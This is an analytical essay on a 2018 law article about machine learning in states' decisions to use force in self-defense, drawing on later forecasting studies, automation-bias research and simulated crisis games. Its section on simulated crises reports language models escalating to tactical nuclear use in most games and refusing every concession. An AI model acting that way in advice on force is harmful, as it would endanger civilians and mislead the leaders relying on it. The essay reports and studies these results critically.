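# Deeks, Lubell and Murray on Machine Learning in States' Decisions to Use Force

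## The article and the law of self-defense it applies

*Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2018) is an international law article by Ashley Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray about what happens when governments use machine learning to help decide whether to use force against another state. Machine learning software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by hand. Deeks is a professor at the University of Virginia School of Law and was deputy legal adviser at the US National Security Council in 2021–22. Lubell and Murray were at the University of Essex when they wrote the article. The three posted it on 16 November 2018, and it appeared in volume 10 of the *Journal of National Security Law & Policy*, so later writers often date it to 2019.

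*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks 2018), published the day the article was posted, introduced it with a story from a New York Times blog. Estonian and Russian patrols meet on their border, each with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle. The Russian robot classifies the shot as an attack, and in less than a second both robots are firing at people. The story opened a blog piece about autonomous weapons, which select and fire at targets without a further human decision. Deeks noted that the two countries were at peace when the shooting began.

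Most of the debate about military AI concerned the law of armed conflict (*jus in bello*), which governs how force may be used once fighting has begun. The border story raises an earlier question, which belongs to the law on the resort to force (*jus ad bellum*): when may a state use force against or inside another state at all? Deeks wrote that the article was, "we think, the first project" to consider AI's role in that area of law. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, found that international lawyers had still given the subject little attention.

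Deeks, Lubell and Murray aimed to predict how states would use machine learning in decisions to use force, identify the legal problems and recommend precautions. They did not assume that a new technology needs new law. They saw three difficulties: some acts of self-defense would become automatic, leaders might defer to machine analysis of uncertain quality, and a state might be unable to explain why it had used force. They left open which of their recommendations are legal duties and which are only good policy.

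### From the ban on force to the armed attack

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to use or threaten force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. A government that wants to use force without the UN Security Council's authorization will usually have to rely on Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". Collective self-defense means helping another state that is exercising its own right. As Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) explains, the defending state must report its action to the Council immediately, and its right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace.

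In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for force that is serious in its scale and effects. A small border incident may therefore break Article 2(4) without giving the victim a right to respond with force. Roscini notes that the United States disagrees and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. An American legal adviser and one from another state can thus reach different answers from the same facts, even when no software is involved.

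Timing is a minor issue during an attack, because everyone accepts that the victim may fight to stop it. An armed response after the attack has ended looks like a reprisal, which is unlawful. But if the attack was part of a wider campaign, the victim may use force to prevent the next attack.

### Striking before the attack

The hard case is anticipatory self-defense, the use of force before an armed attack has begun. On the strictest reading of Article 51 it is never lawful, because no attack has "occurred". Many states and scholars accept a narrow exception that goes back to the *Caroline* incident of 1837. A force from British-ruled Canada crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamboat that had been carrying supplies to Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant,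 overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers call the required closeness of the attack imminence. Roscini regards even this exception as debatable and would limit it to an attack that is unavoidable and so near that no time remains to try anything else.

Others would let a state act in the "last feasible window of opportunity", the last moment at which it can still defend itself effectively, even if the attack is some way off. Deeks and colleagues report that supporters apply this idea particularly to cyber operations and weapons of mass destruction. They describe these positions without choosing between them, but the choice affects how a state could use machine learning. On the strictest reading of Article 51, a forecast can lead a state to put its forces on alert but can never by itself make a first strike lawful. Under the *Caroline* formula, a forecast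 has to cover only a short time. Under the window test, a government must judge what another government has resolved to do at some later date. This is where a machine's estimate would matter most and be hardest to check.

Michael Schmitt, who has defended the window test since 2003, set out its conditions in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). The adversary must have the capability to attack and have irrevocably committed itself to doing so, and the victim must be about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. Schmitt applied the test to Israel's strikes on Iran of 13 June 2025. Nobody claimed that Iran had a nuclear weapon, so he stretched "capability" to include the likelihood of getting one soon. Even then, he thought lawyers could reasonably argue the case either way. He wrote that the strikes failed the older standard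 of imminence.

Kevin Jon Heller replied in *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025) that the window test has no standing in law. He counted at most four states that support it: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Israel. He contrasted them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose ministers declared in 2019 that Article 51 is restrictive and should not be reinterpreted. Heller also pointed out that when Schmitt rejected Russia's justification for invading Ukraine in a 2022 analysis, Schmitt listed an existing capability to attack among the essential conditions. Heller argued that a test so easily loosened encourages good-faith mistakes about an enemy's intentions as well as pretexts for aggression.

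Heller has the stronger argument about the law as it stands. The passages he quotes from the Non-Aligned ministers condemn "pre-emptive attack" without naming the window test, but a bloc that wants Article 51 read restrictively can hardly accept the loosest form of anticipatory self-defense. A rule of customary international law requires a general practice that states accept as law, and the support of four states is not enough to establish one. A legal adviser would do well to treat the window test as the position of a few governments, not as a settled rule that programmers can build into a system.

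However, those few governments include some of the most active users of force. The United States began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026, and in its 10 March letter to the Security Council it argued that any assessment of imminence had to take account of decades of Iranian conduct. In the Just Security analysis, a lawyer who had helped draft earlier letters of this kind found the argument unconvincing. Past wrongs do not show that an attack is coming, and the Omani mediators had expected talks with Iran to continue the following week.

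### Necessity and proportionality

Even the victim of a clear armed attack must meet two further conditions, which come from customary law rather than the wording of Article 51. One is necessity, which means that no reasonable peaceful alternative is available. Depending on the attack, the alternatives might be negotiation, sanctions, police action or cyber defenses that fall short of force. Roscini explains that a government does not have to try these first if it could reasonably expect them to fail. During an attack, lawyers come close to presuming that peaceful means are inadequate. Necessity is harder to show the further the attack is in the past or future. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court found that the United States had acted without necessity because its measures began months after the collapse of the rebel offensive in El Salvador that they were supposed to answer.

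Proportionality limits how far the response may go. One school compares the response with the attack. The International Court seemed to do this in 2003. A mine laid by an unidentified party had damaged one American warship and killed no one, and the Court held that the United States had gone too far by destroying two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft in response. Most scholars, including Deeks and colleagues, instead compare the response with its purpose, so force must be proportionate to defeating the attack or the threat. This reading is better because a strict rule that the response must match the attack could deprive a state of the only defense that works. The amount of destruction, the duration of the response and its geographical reach still count as evidence that a state has gone beyond defense. When Uganda said it was defending itself against raids across its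 border, the Court found that seizing airports and towns many hundreds of kilometers away in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was neither necessary nor proportionate.

The law of armed conflict has its own rule of proportionality, which is easy to confuse with the one in self-defense. It requires a commander to ask whether the expected incidental harm to civilians from a single planned attack would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. In self-defense, a government asks whether its response as a whole goes further than stopping the armed attack requires. That assessment covers harm to civilians, the enemy's forces, third states and the environment. Bombing a remote barracks with no civilians nearby, for example, may satisfy the law of armed conflict but still be disproportionate as self-defense if the barracks had nothing to do with the armed attack and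 destroying it did nothing to end that attack. The defending state must satisfy both bodies of law and keep reviewing necessity and proportionality for as long as the fighting lasts.

### Machine learning and its four uses

These rules require a government to make a series of predictions, and machine learning can produce predictions. In *High Tech International Law*, a talk on the wider subject, Deeks explained the method with an example about X-rays. Programmers show a system a thousand images of lung cancer. The system then predicts whether each of a hundred new images shows the disease, learns which predictions were right, adjusts the weight it gives to different features and gradually becomes more reliable. People may never find out which features it relies on, so critics call such systems black boxes.

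The system finds correlation, not causation. It can show, with measurable accuracy, that a certain outcome is likely to follow when certain inputs are present. A model might find that troop movements came before past attacks, but that would not explain why a government moved its troops this time.

Deeks and colleagues expected states to put such systems to four uses. The most obvious is to forecast an attack, for instance from the movement of missile launchers. A forecasting system could also help a state weigh the harm from a wrong decision: the damage it would suffer if it waited and the attack came, the damage it would cause by striking when no attack was coming, and the damage the enemy would do in return. Health services routinely make such calculations, but Deeks and colleagues doubted that leaders are as careful before they go to war.

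A state might also let a machine start a forcible response without a human deciding at the time, which Deeks, Lubell and Murray call automatic self-defense. Their main example is a cyber defense that detects an incoming attack and hacks back to disable the computers behind it.

Software could also help states assess necessity and proportionality. It might recommend striking a command center instead of a missile installation because that would stop the attack more effectively. Deeks, Lubell and Murray imagined several programs working together, including one to assess whether force is necessary and another to predict the effects of the response.

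The remaining use is by the aggressor. An attacker that knows its victim relies on an automated defense could launch its operation through critical infrastructure in a third country. If the victim's system strikes back at that infrastructure, the third country has a reason to retaliate, which could start a war between two states that had no quarrel.

A decision-support system only forecasts or recommends, and people still decide. Roscini describes decision support as the main role of AI today. Automatic self-defense is different in kind because people learn what the machine has done only after it acts.

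### The verdict and the open questions

Deeks, Lubell and Murray thought it inevitable that governments would adopt machine learning in some form, so they focused on where to use it. They concluded that it could make decisions about force more accurate in some situations, but that states should be "exceedingly cautious" in others. They were most comfortable with using it to detect live cyber attacks, which leave measurable traces, and much less comfortable with using it to predict another government's intentions. Their conclusion is sensible but modest, since an adviser who accepts it still has to work out which systems call for such caution.

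The article closes with questions for which the authors had no evidence yet, including whether machine learning will make states more or less likely to use force. The tools might strengthen countries that already have advanced militaries and lower the barriers that now keep them from using force. Roscini describes another way that force could become more likely. Some scholars have suggested that the law should allow states to act earlier if AI predicts attacks better than people do. He answers that a probability is not a certainty, and that a longer warning leaves more time for a peaceful solution. The second point is stronger because it holds however good the predictions become. A government that learns of an attack months ahead will find it harder to show that force was its only choice.

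Machine learning systems could also either strengthen or weaken deterrence. Two militaries that have openly deployed them might hesitate to attack each other. But Article 51 deters aggressors only if they expect the victim to hit back at them, and Deeks and colleagues feared that machine learning would make it easier to hide who was behind an attack. They also worried about democratic control, because some constitutions give parliament a role in the decision to go to war, and a cyber defense that responds instantly leaves no time for a vote.

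## Testing whether an algorithm can predict an attack or weigh a response

Before a legal adviser can rely on one of these systems, someone has to show that it works. Deeks and colleagues would ask whether an algorithm can do the task in principle, whether there is enough good data to train it, whose assumptions it contains, and whether programmers can turn the legal rule into code. Software that detects cyberattacks does much better on these tests than software that forecasts invasions.

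### Cyberattacks and invasions

A cyberattack travels through a network as data, so a defensive program can match it to the pattern of a known attack or flag communications that are unusual for that network. Hackers attack networks constantly, so programmers have many examples, and they often learn soon afterward whether an alert was right. But the program detects only the intrusion, and the state must also know how much damage the intrusion is doing to decide whether it is an armed attack. The same malicious code might be shutting down a hospital or an empty test server.

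Forecasting an invasion is harder. Deeks, Lubell and Murray point out that there have been relatively few internationally recognized armed attacks since the UN Charter came into force, and that the circumstances vary so much that one case may reveal little about another. Russia massed troops near Ukraine for months before it invaded in 2022, while Argentina's fleet sailed only days before it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. A model trained on the warning signs of one invasion could easily have missed the other.

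Governments also bluff, as Deeks and colleagues illustrate with Iraq's troop movements toward the Kuwaiti border during the 1990s. A bluff works only if it looks like preparation for an attack, so more satellite images of the troops may not help to tell the two apart. The leader may also not have decided whether to attack, leaving no plan for the system to detect. Deeks and colleagues suggest that states may need to postpone building such systems until they have enough data, but states could wait indefinitely because the missing data would have to come from more wars.

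With so few cases, the programmers' choice of which ones to include matters a great deal. A state reluctant to use force would train its system on different historical examples from a state that reads the Charter permissively, and either could build in mistaken beliefs about a particular rival. The dispute over what counts as an armed attack adds to the problem. A team that follows the United States and labels every unlawful use of force an armed attack will have many more examples than a team that follows the International Court of Justice, but its system will predict unlawful uses of force in general rather than the narrower category that the Court counts as armed attacks.

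### What an alarm is worth

Rare events are hard to predict even with a system that seems very accurate. Suppose, in an example that does not come from Deeks and colleagues, that a system catches 90% of coming attacks and gives a false alarm in 2% of the crises that would end without an attack. How much a government should trust an alarm then depends on how often crises end in attack.

| Crises that end in attack | Attacks in 2,000 crises | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
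|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 10 | 9 | about 40 | about 18% |
| 1 in 20 | 100 | 90 | 38 | about 70% |

The system is the same in both rows. At the lower rate, more than four in five alarms are false, because so many crises are peaceful and the system wrongly flags some of them.

A government may be unable to tell which row is closer to the truth. If it had records of 100 comparable crises, two of which ended in attack, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate of attack would run from about 0.2% to 7%. The share of alarms that are true could then be anywhere from about 10% to 77%. The 90% figure would also be uncertain, because a system that caught nine out of ten past attacks might have a true catch rate as low as 55%. A government that strikes first may never find out whether the alarm was true, so it cannot easily learn from its mistakes.

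The state then has to use this probability in the comparison of harms that Deeks and colleagues describe. In the same illustration, suppose that an enemy attack would do 100 units of damage, a mistaken strike 40 and the enemy's retaliation 30. Assume that a first strike would prevent the attack and that the enemy would retaliate whether or not the alarm was true. If 18% of alarms are true, waiting leads to 18 units of damage on average and striking to about 63. If 70% are true, waiting leads to 70 units and striking to 42. Changing only the assumed rate of attack therefore changes the better choice from waiting to striking.

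This calculation does not settle whether a strike is lawful, because a state that would suffer less by striking first must still show that it had no reasonable peaceful alternative. The calculation leaves out those alternatives, along with simple precautions such as putting forces on alert.

Deeks and colleagues object to a machine that reports only a 90% likelihood of attack, and the example shows one reason why. A leader who hears "90%" may not ask whether the figure is the share of past attacks the system caught or the chance that this alarm is true. Deeks and colleagues want the system to list its evidence, such as satellite images of troop movements and the rival's past behavior in similar circumstances. People could then add what they know and notice what is missing.

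Deeks and colleagues leave open whether a system must exceed human accuracy or only match it before a state uses it. The answer should depend on what the government will do when the system raises an alarm. An alarm with an 18% chance of being true is a good reason to call in more analysts and telephone the other side's foreign minister, but it doesn't justify an airstrike.

Militaries may accept high error rates in practice. Roscini cites reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that rates how likely individual Palestinians are to belong to armed groups. It apparently gave false positives in 10% of cases during testing, and Israel used it with limited human supervision. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* that in the spring of 2026 the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source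 told CNN that the episode "almost started a war".

### What forecasting tests have found

Recent tests of conflict forecasting mostly measure how well models predict whether violence will get worse in places that are already violent. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, used 660 cases from 22 countries. The task was to predict escalation, defined as deaths from armed conflict over the next 30 days exceeding 130% of their recent level, which happened in a fifth of the cases. Nemkova compared two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, with a simple statistical model that used eleven measures of recent violence and no country names. Each received an F1 score, which combines the share of its escalation predictions that were right with the share of actual escalations it predicted. A perfect score is 1. The simple model scored 0.402, Llama 0.374 and GPT-4o 0.333, the same as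 predicting escalation every time. Even the simple model was right in only about three of every ten escalations it predicted, and it missed about four in ten of those that occurred.

The language models' predictions depended mostly on the country rather than the month. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries that get little English-language news coverage relative to the violence they suffer. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and missed all five escalations that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Deeks, Lubell and Murray had warned that programmers might build in preconceptions about particular states. These models seem to have absorbed such preconceptions from their training data.

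The main test was difficult for the language models because Nemkova gave them only the country's name and the dates. Adding a three-month trend in violent events lowered their overall scores. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), Nemkova and Indukuri gave Llama much fuller evidence on 310 cases from five countries. Their best method predicted 68% of the escalations, but only about a quarter of its predictions of escalation were correct. Both studies used models from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

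A newer model may still have trouble predicting the start of a conflict, the event that matters most to a state that fears invasion. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) explains that a model trained to minimize its error is unlikely to predict an onset, because onsets are so rare that forecasting one is usually a mistake. It proposes rewarding models separately for correctly predicting onsets in places that have been quiet.

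In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested more recent models on the Iran war, which began after the models' training data ended. They picked 11 moments, gave each model only news published before that moment, and asked 42 checkable questions in all. For 27 February, the day before the US and Israeli strikes, the models' answers generally described the American build-up as more than routine signaling. But the answers differed on whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave weight to reports of progress from Omani mediators and treated the build-up mainly as leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the diplomatic path much less likely.

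Claude was right, but bluffing remained a problem even with much better software. A single crisis that ended in war also cannot show how often a model would predict war in crises that end peacefully, since even a model that always predicted war would have done well on 27 February.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared language models with human forecasters on 464 general questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models seemed to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. That gap may have narrowed since. In *Hány menekült jön, hol lesz háború?*, Bedő (2026) reported in July that AI was starting to outdo the people who bet on such events on the prediction market Polymarket.

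Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, mention two reported military tests of systems meant to anticipate an adversary's attacks, one by the consultancy Rhombus Power and one by Silicon Valley contractors working with US special forces. They give no accuracy figures for either. The contractors' tool was meant to predict Taliban attacks, which were part of an ongoing war and frequent enough to supply data. Even if it worked, that would not show that a similar tool could predict a government's decision to invade another country.

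### Acting on a distant forecast

In 2022, Grimal and Pollard argued in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* that the law should let states strike earlier if forecasts became very good. Under current law, a state that in 2021 foresees an attack in 2029 can hardly claim that force is its last resort, because it has eight years to try something else. Grimal and Pollard would apply the last-resort test as of 2029. The state could act in 2021 if the machine's calculation of every possible move showed that force would be the last resort by 2029. They compare the machine to a chess engine that calculates a game from the opening to the end. They fear that a state that waits until the missiles are in the air will have nothing left to defend, and they think that acting sooner could do less harm.

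Their test has three phases. The system must first verify that a rival is making a grave and unlawful threat and will be able and willing to carry it out. It must then apply the necessity requirement at the forecast date. Finally, it must check that the target is military and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. In this last phase it must also assess whether the damage could be repaired afterwards, which current law does not require.

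Grimal and Pollard try the test on an imaginary island state, Europa. Hegemone, a distant nuclear rival, has been disrupting Europa's public services with cyberattacks and is gathering troops on a nearby island for what it calls an exercise. Grimal and Pollard accept that current law would probably not let Europa strike. Their main proposal, which they call "self-defense by proxy", is that AI should be able to run influence operations that lead other people to use force against Hegemone. They leave open whether AI should also be able to order a direct attack.

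Roscini's answer that a probability is not a certainty applies to the chess comparison. A real crisis has no limit on participants or moves, so software can describe possible futures but cannot identify the one that will happen. Grimal and Pollard concede that no existing machine predicts every outcome correctly and that the real world has a potentially infinite number of variables, though they expect future systems to do better. But chess players can see the whole board, and even the best engines do not calculate every possible game. Conflict forecasts also get worse further into the future. In *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025), models using news reports scored almost twice as high as a strong baseline one month ahead, but the useful signal faded in longer forecasts, which extended to six months at most.

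His other answer, that a longer warning leaves more time for peaceful means, applies to the 2029 example, because talks that would be useless in 2029 might still work in 2021. Grimal and Pollard would let the machine act when an attack is inevitable "without further action", but that action could be peaceful. In their scenario, Europa could remind the nearby island's government of their old friendship and of the danger of hosting Hegemone's troops. A machine that could predict every move should also be able to find the moves that avoid a war.

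Roscini thinks AI could analyze past conflicts and diplomatic messages, run more realistic wargames and help a government judge whether measures short of force would work. He also suggests adapting the software some courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, so that it estimates whether an attacker will strike again. But he recognizes that there is far less data on self-defense between states than on crime.

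Better prediction could still matter under existing law. For those who accept anticipatory self-defense, a reliable warning of an attack in the next few hours could help show that the attack was imminent.

### Putting the law into a system

Assessing whether a response is proportionate means predicting how much harm it will do and judging whether that harm goes further than the defensive purpose requires. Deeks and colleagues thought the prediction was harder than the estimates of civilian harm that militaries already make for single strikes, but similar in kind, so that a solution "may only be a matter of time". Roscini describes tools that simulate blast damage, map where civilians are and estimate environmental harm from satellite images. None of these tools can settle whether the harm would be excessive.

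Deeks and colleagues wrote that a programmer automating that judgment would have to convert "contested and malleable concepts" into "discrete, binary decision trees", or chains of yes-or-no questions. Government agencies had already struggled to automate decisions about welfare benefits and bans on air travel. Deeks and colleagues expected international law to be harder still, because its rules are more general, states disagree about them and a new administration may change its country's position. Roscini treats this as perhaps the main challenge. He adds that AI systems can detect objects but cannot understand concepts, a limitation known as the "semantic gap", and he doubts that code can capture an idea like reasonableness as it can a speed limit.

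This description of the technology is out of date. A current language model can take a legal standard in ordinary words and a description of the facts, and give a reasoned answer without anyone writing a decision tree. In the Iran test, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned that NATO's collective defense clause did not apply because Iran had not directly attacked a member state. Roscini's source for the semantic gap is a Red Cross report from 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. Even in 2018, the objection was a poor fit for an article about machine learning, which does not depend on handwritten rules.

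Erskine and Miller argue that language models only imitate judgment. The models produce statistically likely text, so in their view a model is always making things up, and some of what it makes up happens to be true. But knowing how a model produces its text is not enough to tell how often its answers are right. Erskine and Miller's more practical worry is that fluent answers lead people to assume the system has been seeking the truth.

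Deeks later proposed a way around the encoding problem in *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). The paper is about the rules for fighting a war, but her method would also work for decisions to use force. Lawyers identify the applicable law, programmers train the system on factors relevant to it, and lawyers then interpret the system's predictions. In a self-defense case, the software might estimate the chance that sanctions would stop further attacks. A lawyer would decide whether that chance was high enough to make sanctions a reasonable alternative to force.

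Whoever interprets the law must still choose between rival readings. Given the same intelligence, a system that applies the *Caroline* formula and one that applies the "last window" test could reach opposite conclusions about Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025. A handwritten decision tree would at least show which reading the programmers had chosen. The reading a language model applies may depend on its training data and the wording of the question, and its answer may not identify that reading. A government could reduce this risk by writing its legal position into the system's instructions. It could also ask for an answer under each of the main readings, so that its leaders can see when the legality of a strike depends on a disputed rule.

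Checking the answers is also difficult. The International Court of Justice has decided few self-defense cases, and the models were probably trained on those judgments. A model that gives the right answer about Nicaragua may be repeating the judgment from its training data. Li and colleagues chose a new war for this reason, and they cite research showing that telling a model to pretend not to know an outcome does not reliably work. Their NATO question is set at the moment when two missiles flew toward British bases on Cyprus. To check a model's answer, a lawyer would need to know whether the model had seen that news and whether an attack on the bases would trigger NATO's collective defense clause.

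Lawyers testing a system would therefore have to write new cases. They could change one fact at a time, such as how long the response lasts or how far it reaches beyond the border, and check whether the answer changes in the right direction. They could also swap the names of the two states. If the system then rates the same bombing as proportionate for an ally but disproportionate for a rival, it has failed under any reading of the law.

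## Deciding what leaders must judge and what a machine may do alone

Once a government knows how well a system works, it must decide how much authority to give the system. Deeks and colleagues consider letting software inform a decision, as decision-support systems do, far less radical than letting it make one, as in automatic self-defense.

The usual demand in the debate about autonomous weapons is for "meaningful human control". Deeks and colleagues find the phrase appealing but too vague to help. Proposed definitions refer to a person's role, information and power over the system, but people interpret each of these differently. Suppose a minister has two minutes to decide whether to approve a strike that software has recommended. She has a role in the decision, a briefing and a veto, but no time to check whether the briefing is right.

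Something similar reportedly happened with Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, cites a report that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm the target was male. He wants control to include both the inclination to reason about ethics and the ability to override the machine, and wants governments to look for where in the decision chain people lose either. This standard is more useful than the slogan because a government can test for it, for example by feeding a false warning into an exercise and seeing whether anyone objects.

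Deeks and colleagues regarded the idea of a computer making the final decision to go to war as science fiction. They worried more about leaders who formally decide but depend on machines for most of what they know, and about cyber defenses that must act before a person can. They also mentioned that a state might want an automatic response in case an attack kills its leaders.

### How errors reach a leader

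A warning of war may depend on several programs. One might translate intercepted calls, another identify the military units involved, a third judge whether those units are ready to fight, and a fourth estimate the chance of attack. Deeks and colleagues warn of a cascade, in which a small bias in one program's output skews the output of the next.

Suppose, for illustration, that the true chance of attack is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each of the four programs inflates the odds by a quarter. The last one will report about 21%. Each program's error is small, so a government that tests them one at a time could miss the problem. The chain can also make one piece of evidence look like several. If three programs rely on the same mistranslated call, a leader will see the same result from three systems.

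Leaders may not challenge a machine's recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even against one's own judgment. Deeks and colleagues suggest that people defer because they take the calculation for hard science, assume it is beyond human ability, or fear overruling the computer and being wrong. In a crisis, that fear favors acting on a warning, because voters will not forgive a president who dismisses one and then loses a city, while a president who strikes on a false alarm may never have to admit it was false. Deeks and colleagues recommend training people to resist automation bias, but training will not remove the political incentive to act on a warning.

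It is not clear how strong automation bias is among soldiers. In May 2025, researchers wanted to know whether the pressures of battle would make military people more likely to trust a faulty system. They gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point an imaginary task in which they had to identify a military target with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. Defense One (2026) reported that the researchers compared the cadets with 702 demographically similar members of the public, whose answers came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment in nine countries, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They found some evidence that the cadets had a more realistic view of the technology's benefits. This is mildly reassuring about young officers identifying targets, but it is little evidence of how well ministers would judge whether a rival will invade.

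Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied more senior people and strategic decisions. In October 2023 he ran a conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, asking them to judge descriptions that differed in several features at once. Their trust in AI depended on technical and operational features and on how people oversaw the system. However, the experiment measured the trust officers expressed, not whether they would catch a wrong answer, and officers who say they would trust only a well-supervised system may still believe it when it is wrong.

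An explanation would help leaders catch mistakes. If a forecast cites satellite images of troops, a leader can ask whether the troops are there for a yearly exercise. A leader given only "90% likely" can't check the evidence this way. Deeks and colleagues hoped algorithms would also show the weight given to each factor, though they recognized that people might struggle to follow so much detail.

Language models can now explain any answer in fluent prose, but the explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. Evidence that a leader's staff can check for themselves, such as a satellite image, is therefore more useful than the model's explanation.

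### Whether AI advice improves judgment

The best argument for using these systems is that people decide badly without them. Supporters point out that the people who make decisions about war are tired, frightened and subject to well-documented biases. They propose software that ranks possible courses of action and helps commanders picture how a battle might develop. Wearable devices could also warn officials when they are too exhausted to think clearly. Commanders would still decide, using the output as one more piece of evidence.

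Renic agrees that people have a poor record of predicting wars. In February 2022, many Russian and Western experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. But he doubts that AI can estimate the prospect of success in war, because success has no fixed meaning. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the territory lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. Morale and luck are also hard to measure, so a system that works from numbers may neglect them. In Vietnam, American officials relied on body counts and underestimated how long their enemy would keep fighting. Renic argues that software would have correctly forecast a quick NATO victory in Libya in 2011 but left out the political collapse that followed.

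These examples are weak evidence against AI in particular, because it was people who chose to count bodies in Vietnam and who neglected postwar Libya. A current language model could list the dangers of a collapsed state if someone asked. Renic's deeper concern is that officials who get used to receiving probabilities will stop asking such questions. This is plausible, but he supports it mainly with historical analogies rather than studies of officials who have used these systems.

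He also warns of action bias, the tendency to act when doing nothing would be better. Goalkeepers facing a penalty, for instance, tend to dive when they could stay where they are. A screen full of strike options could encourage the same tendency in a government.

For a legal adviser, the riskiest of the supporters' proposals is having a machine rank courses of action. A system trained on military manuals and past battles will have many examples of maneuvers but few of negotiations, so a minister who sees only its top three options may never see the peaceful alternative that the necessity rule requires her to consider. The fatigue monitor doesn't carry this risk, though it collects intimate data about officials. Renic recommends keeping some slack in the process so that people have time to weigh law, politics and ethics. That would also help with the ranking problem if someone used the time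 to add the missing options.

### Language models in simulated crises

Erskine and Miller note that in late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to make their language models available to US government agencies through defense-industry partners. Researchers have since tested how such models behave in a crisis.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each model led an invented nuclear power, and both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, declared an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had declared. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

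At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Two of its games reached all-out nuclear war, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 had described its intended nuclear strikes as "controlled".

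The rules of the game explain part of this. Territory went to whichever side escalated more, and a large enough lead won the game, so players who held back tended to lose territory. No humans played for comparison, so the results cannot show whether people would have been more careful. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings with confidence.

Models seem much more restrained when they give advice without an opponent or a score. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among five options in 76 escalation scenarios. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

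The advice was unstable, however. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something else in others. Models also chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea but 10% when they advised the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. Language may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne's games were all in English, and Jensen and colleagues report its finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

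A single answer from the machine may be due to chance, so staff should ask the question many times, reword it and show the leader how much the answers vary.

Neither study shows what leaders would do with the advice, or how a model would behave after a defense ministry had added its own instructions and intelligence. Newer models have also replaced the ones that Payne tested. Real crises have deadlines, and GPT-5.2 looked cautious until it faced one, so testing a newer model without a deadline could be misleading.

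### Automatic response to a cyberattack

A cyberattack may leave no time to query a model repeatedly or consult a person. When Deeks and colleagues wrote, most cyber defenses acted only on the network they protected, for example by blocking traffic or disconnecting it. They expected some states to let software hack back as well, and set out what such a system would have to do to be lawful.

The software would first have to classify the incoming operation as an armed attack, a lesser use of force or some other unlawful interference. The classification depends largely on the damage, which the software may be unable to detect.

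Next, the program would have to choose a response that the law allows for that kind of operation. On the usual view, only an armed attack justifies force in self-defense. A state may answer lesser violations with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would normally be unlawful and are meant to make the other state stop. It needs no such justification to close its own network. A program that misclassified an ordinary intrusion as an armed attack could therefore cause the state to violate the ban on force, even while working as its programmers intended.

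The response must also be necessary and proportionate. If disconnecting would stop the attack, it is hard to argue that a counterattack is necessary. The argument is stronger for a network that cannot safely disconnect, such as one that controls a power grid. Assessing proportionality would require data on what else depends on the computer the software is about to disable, which might include a town's water supply.

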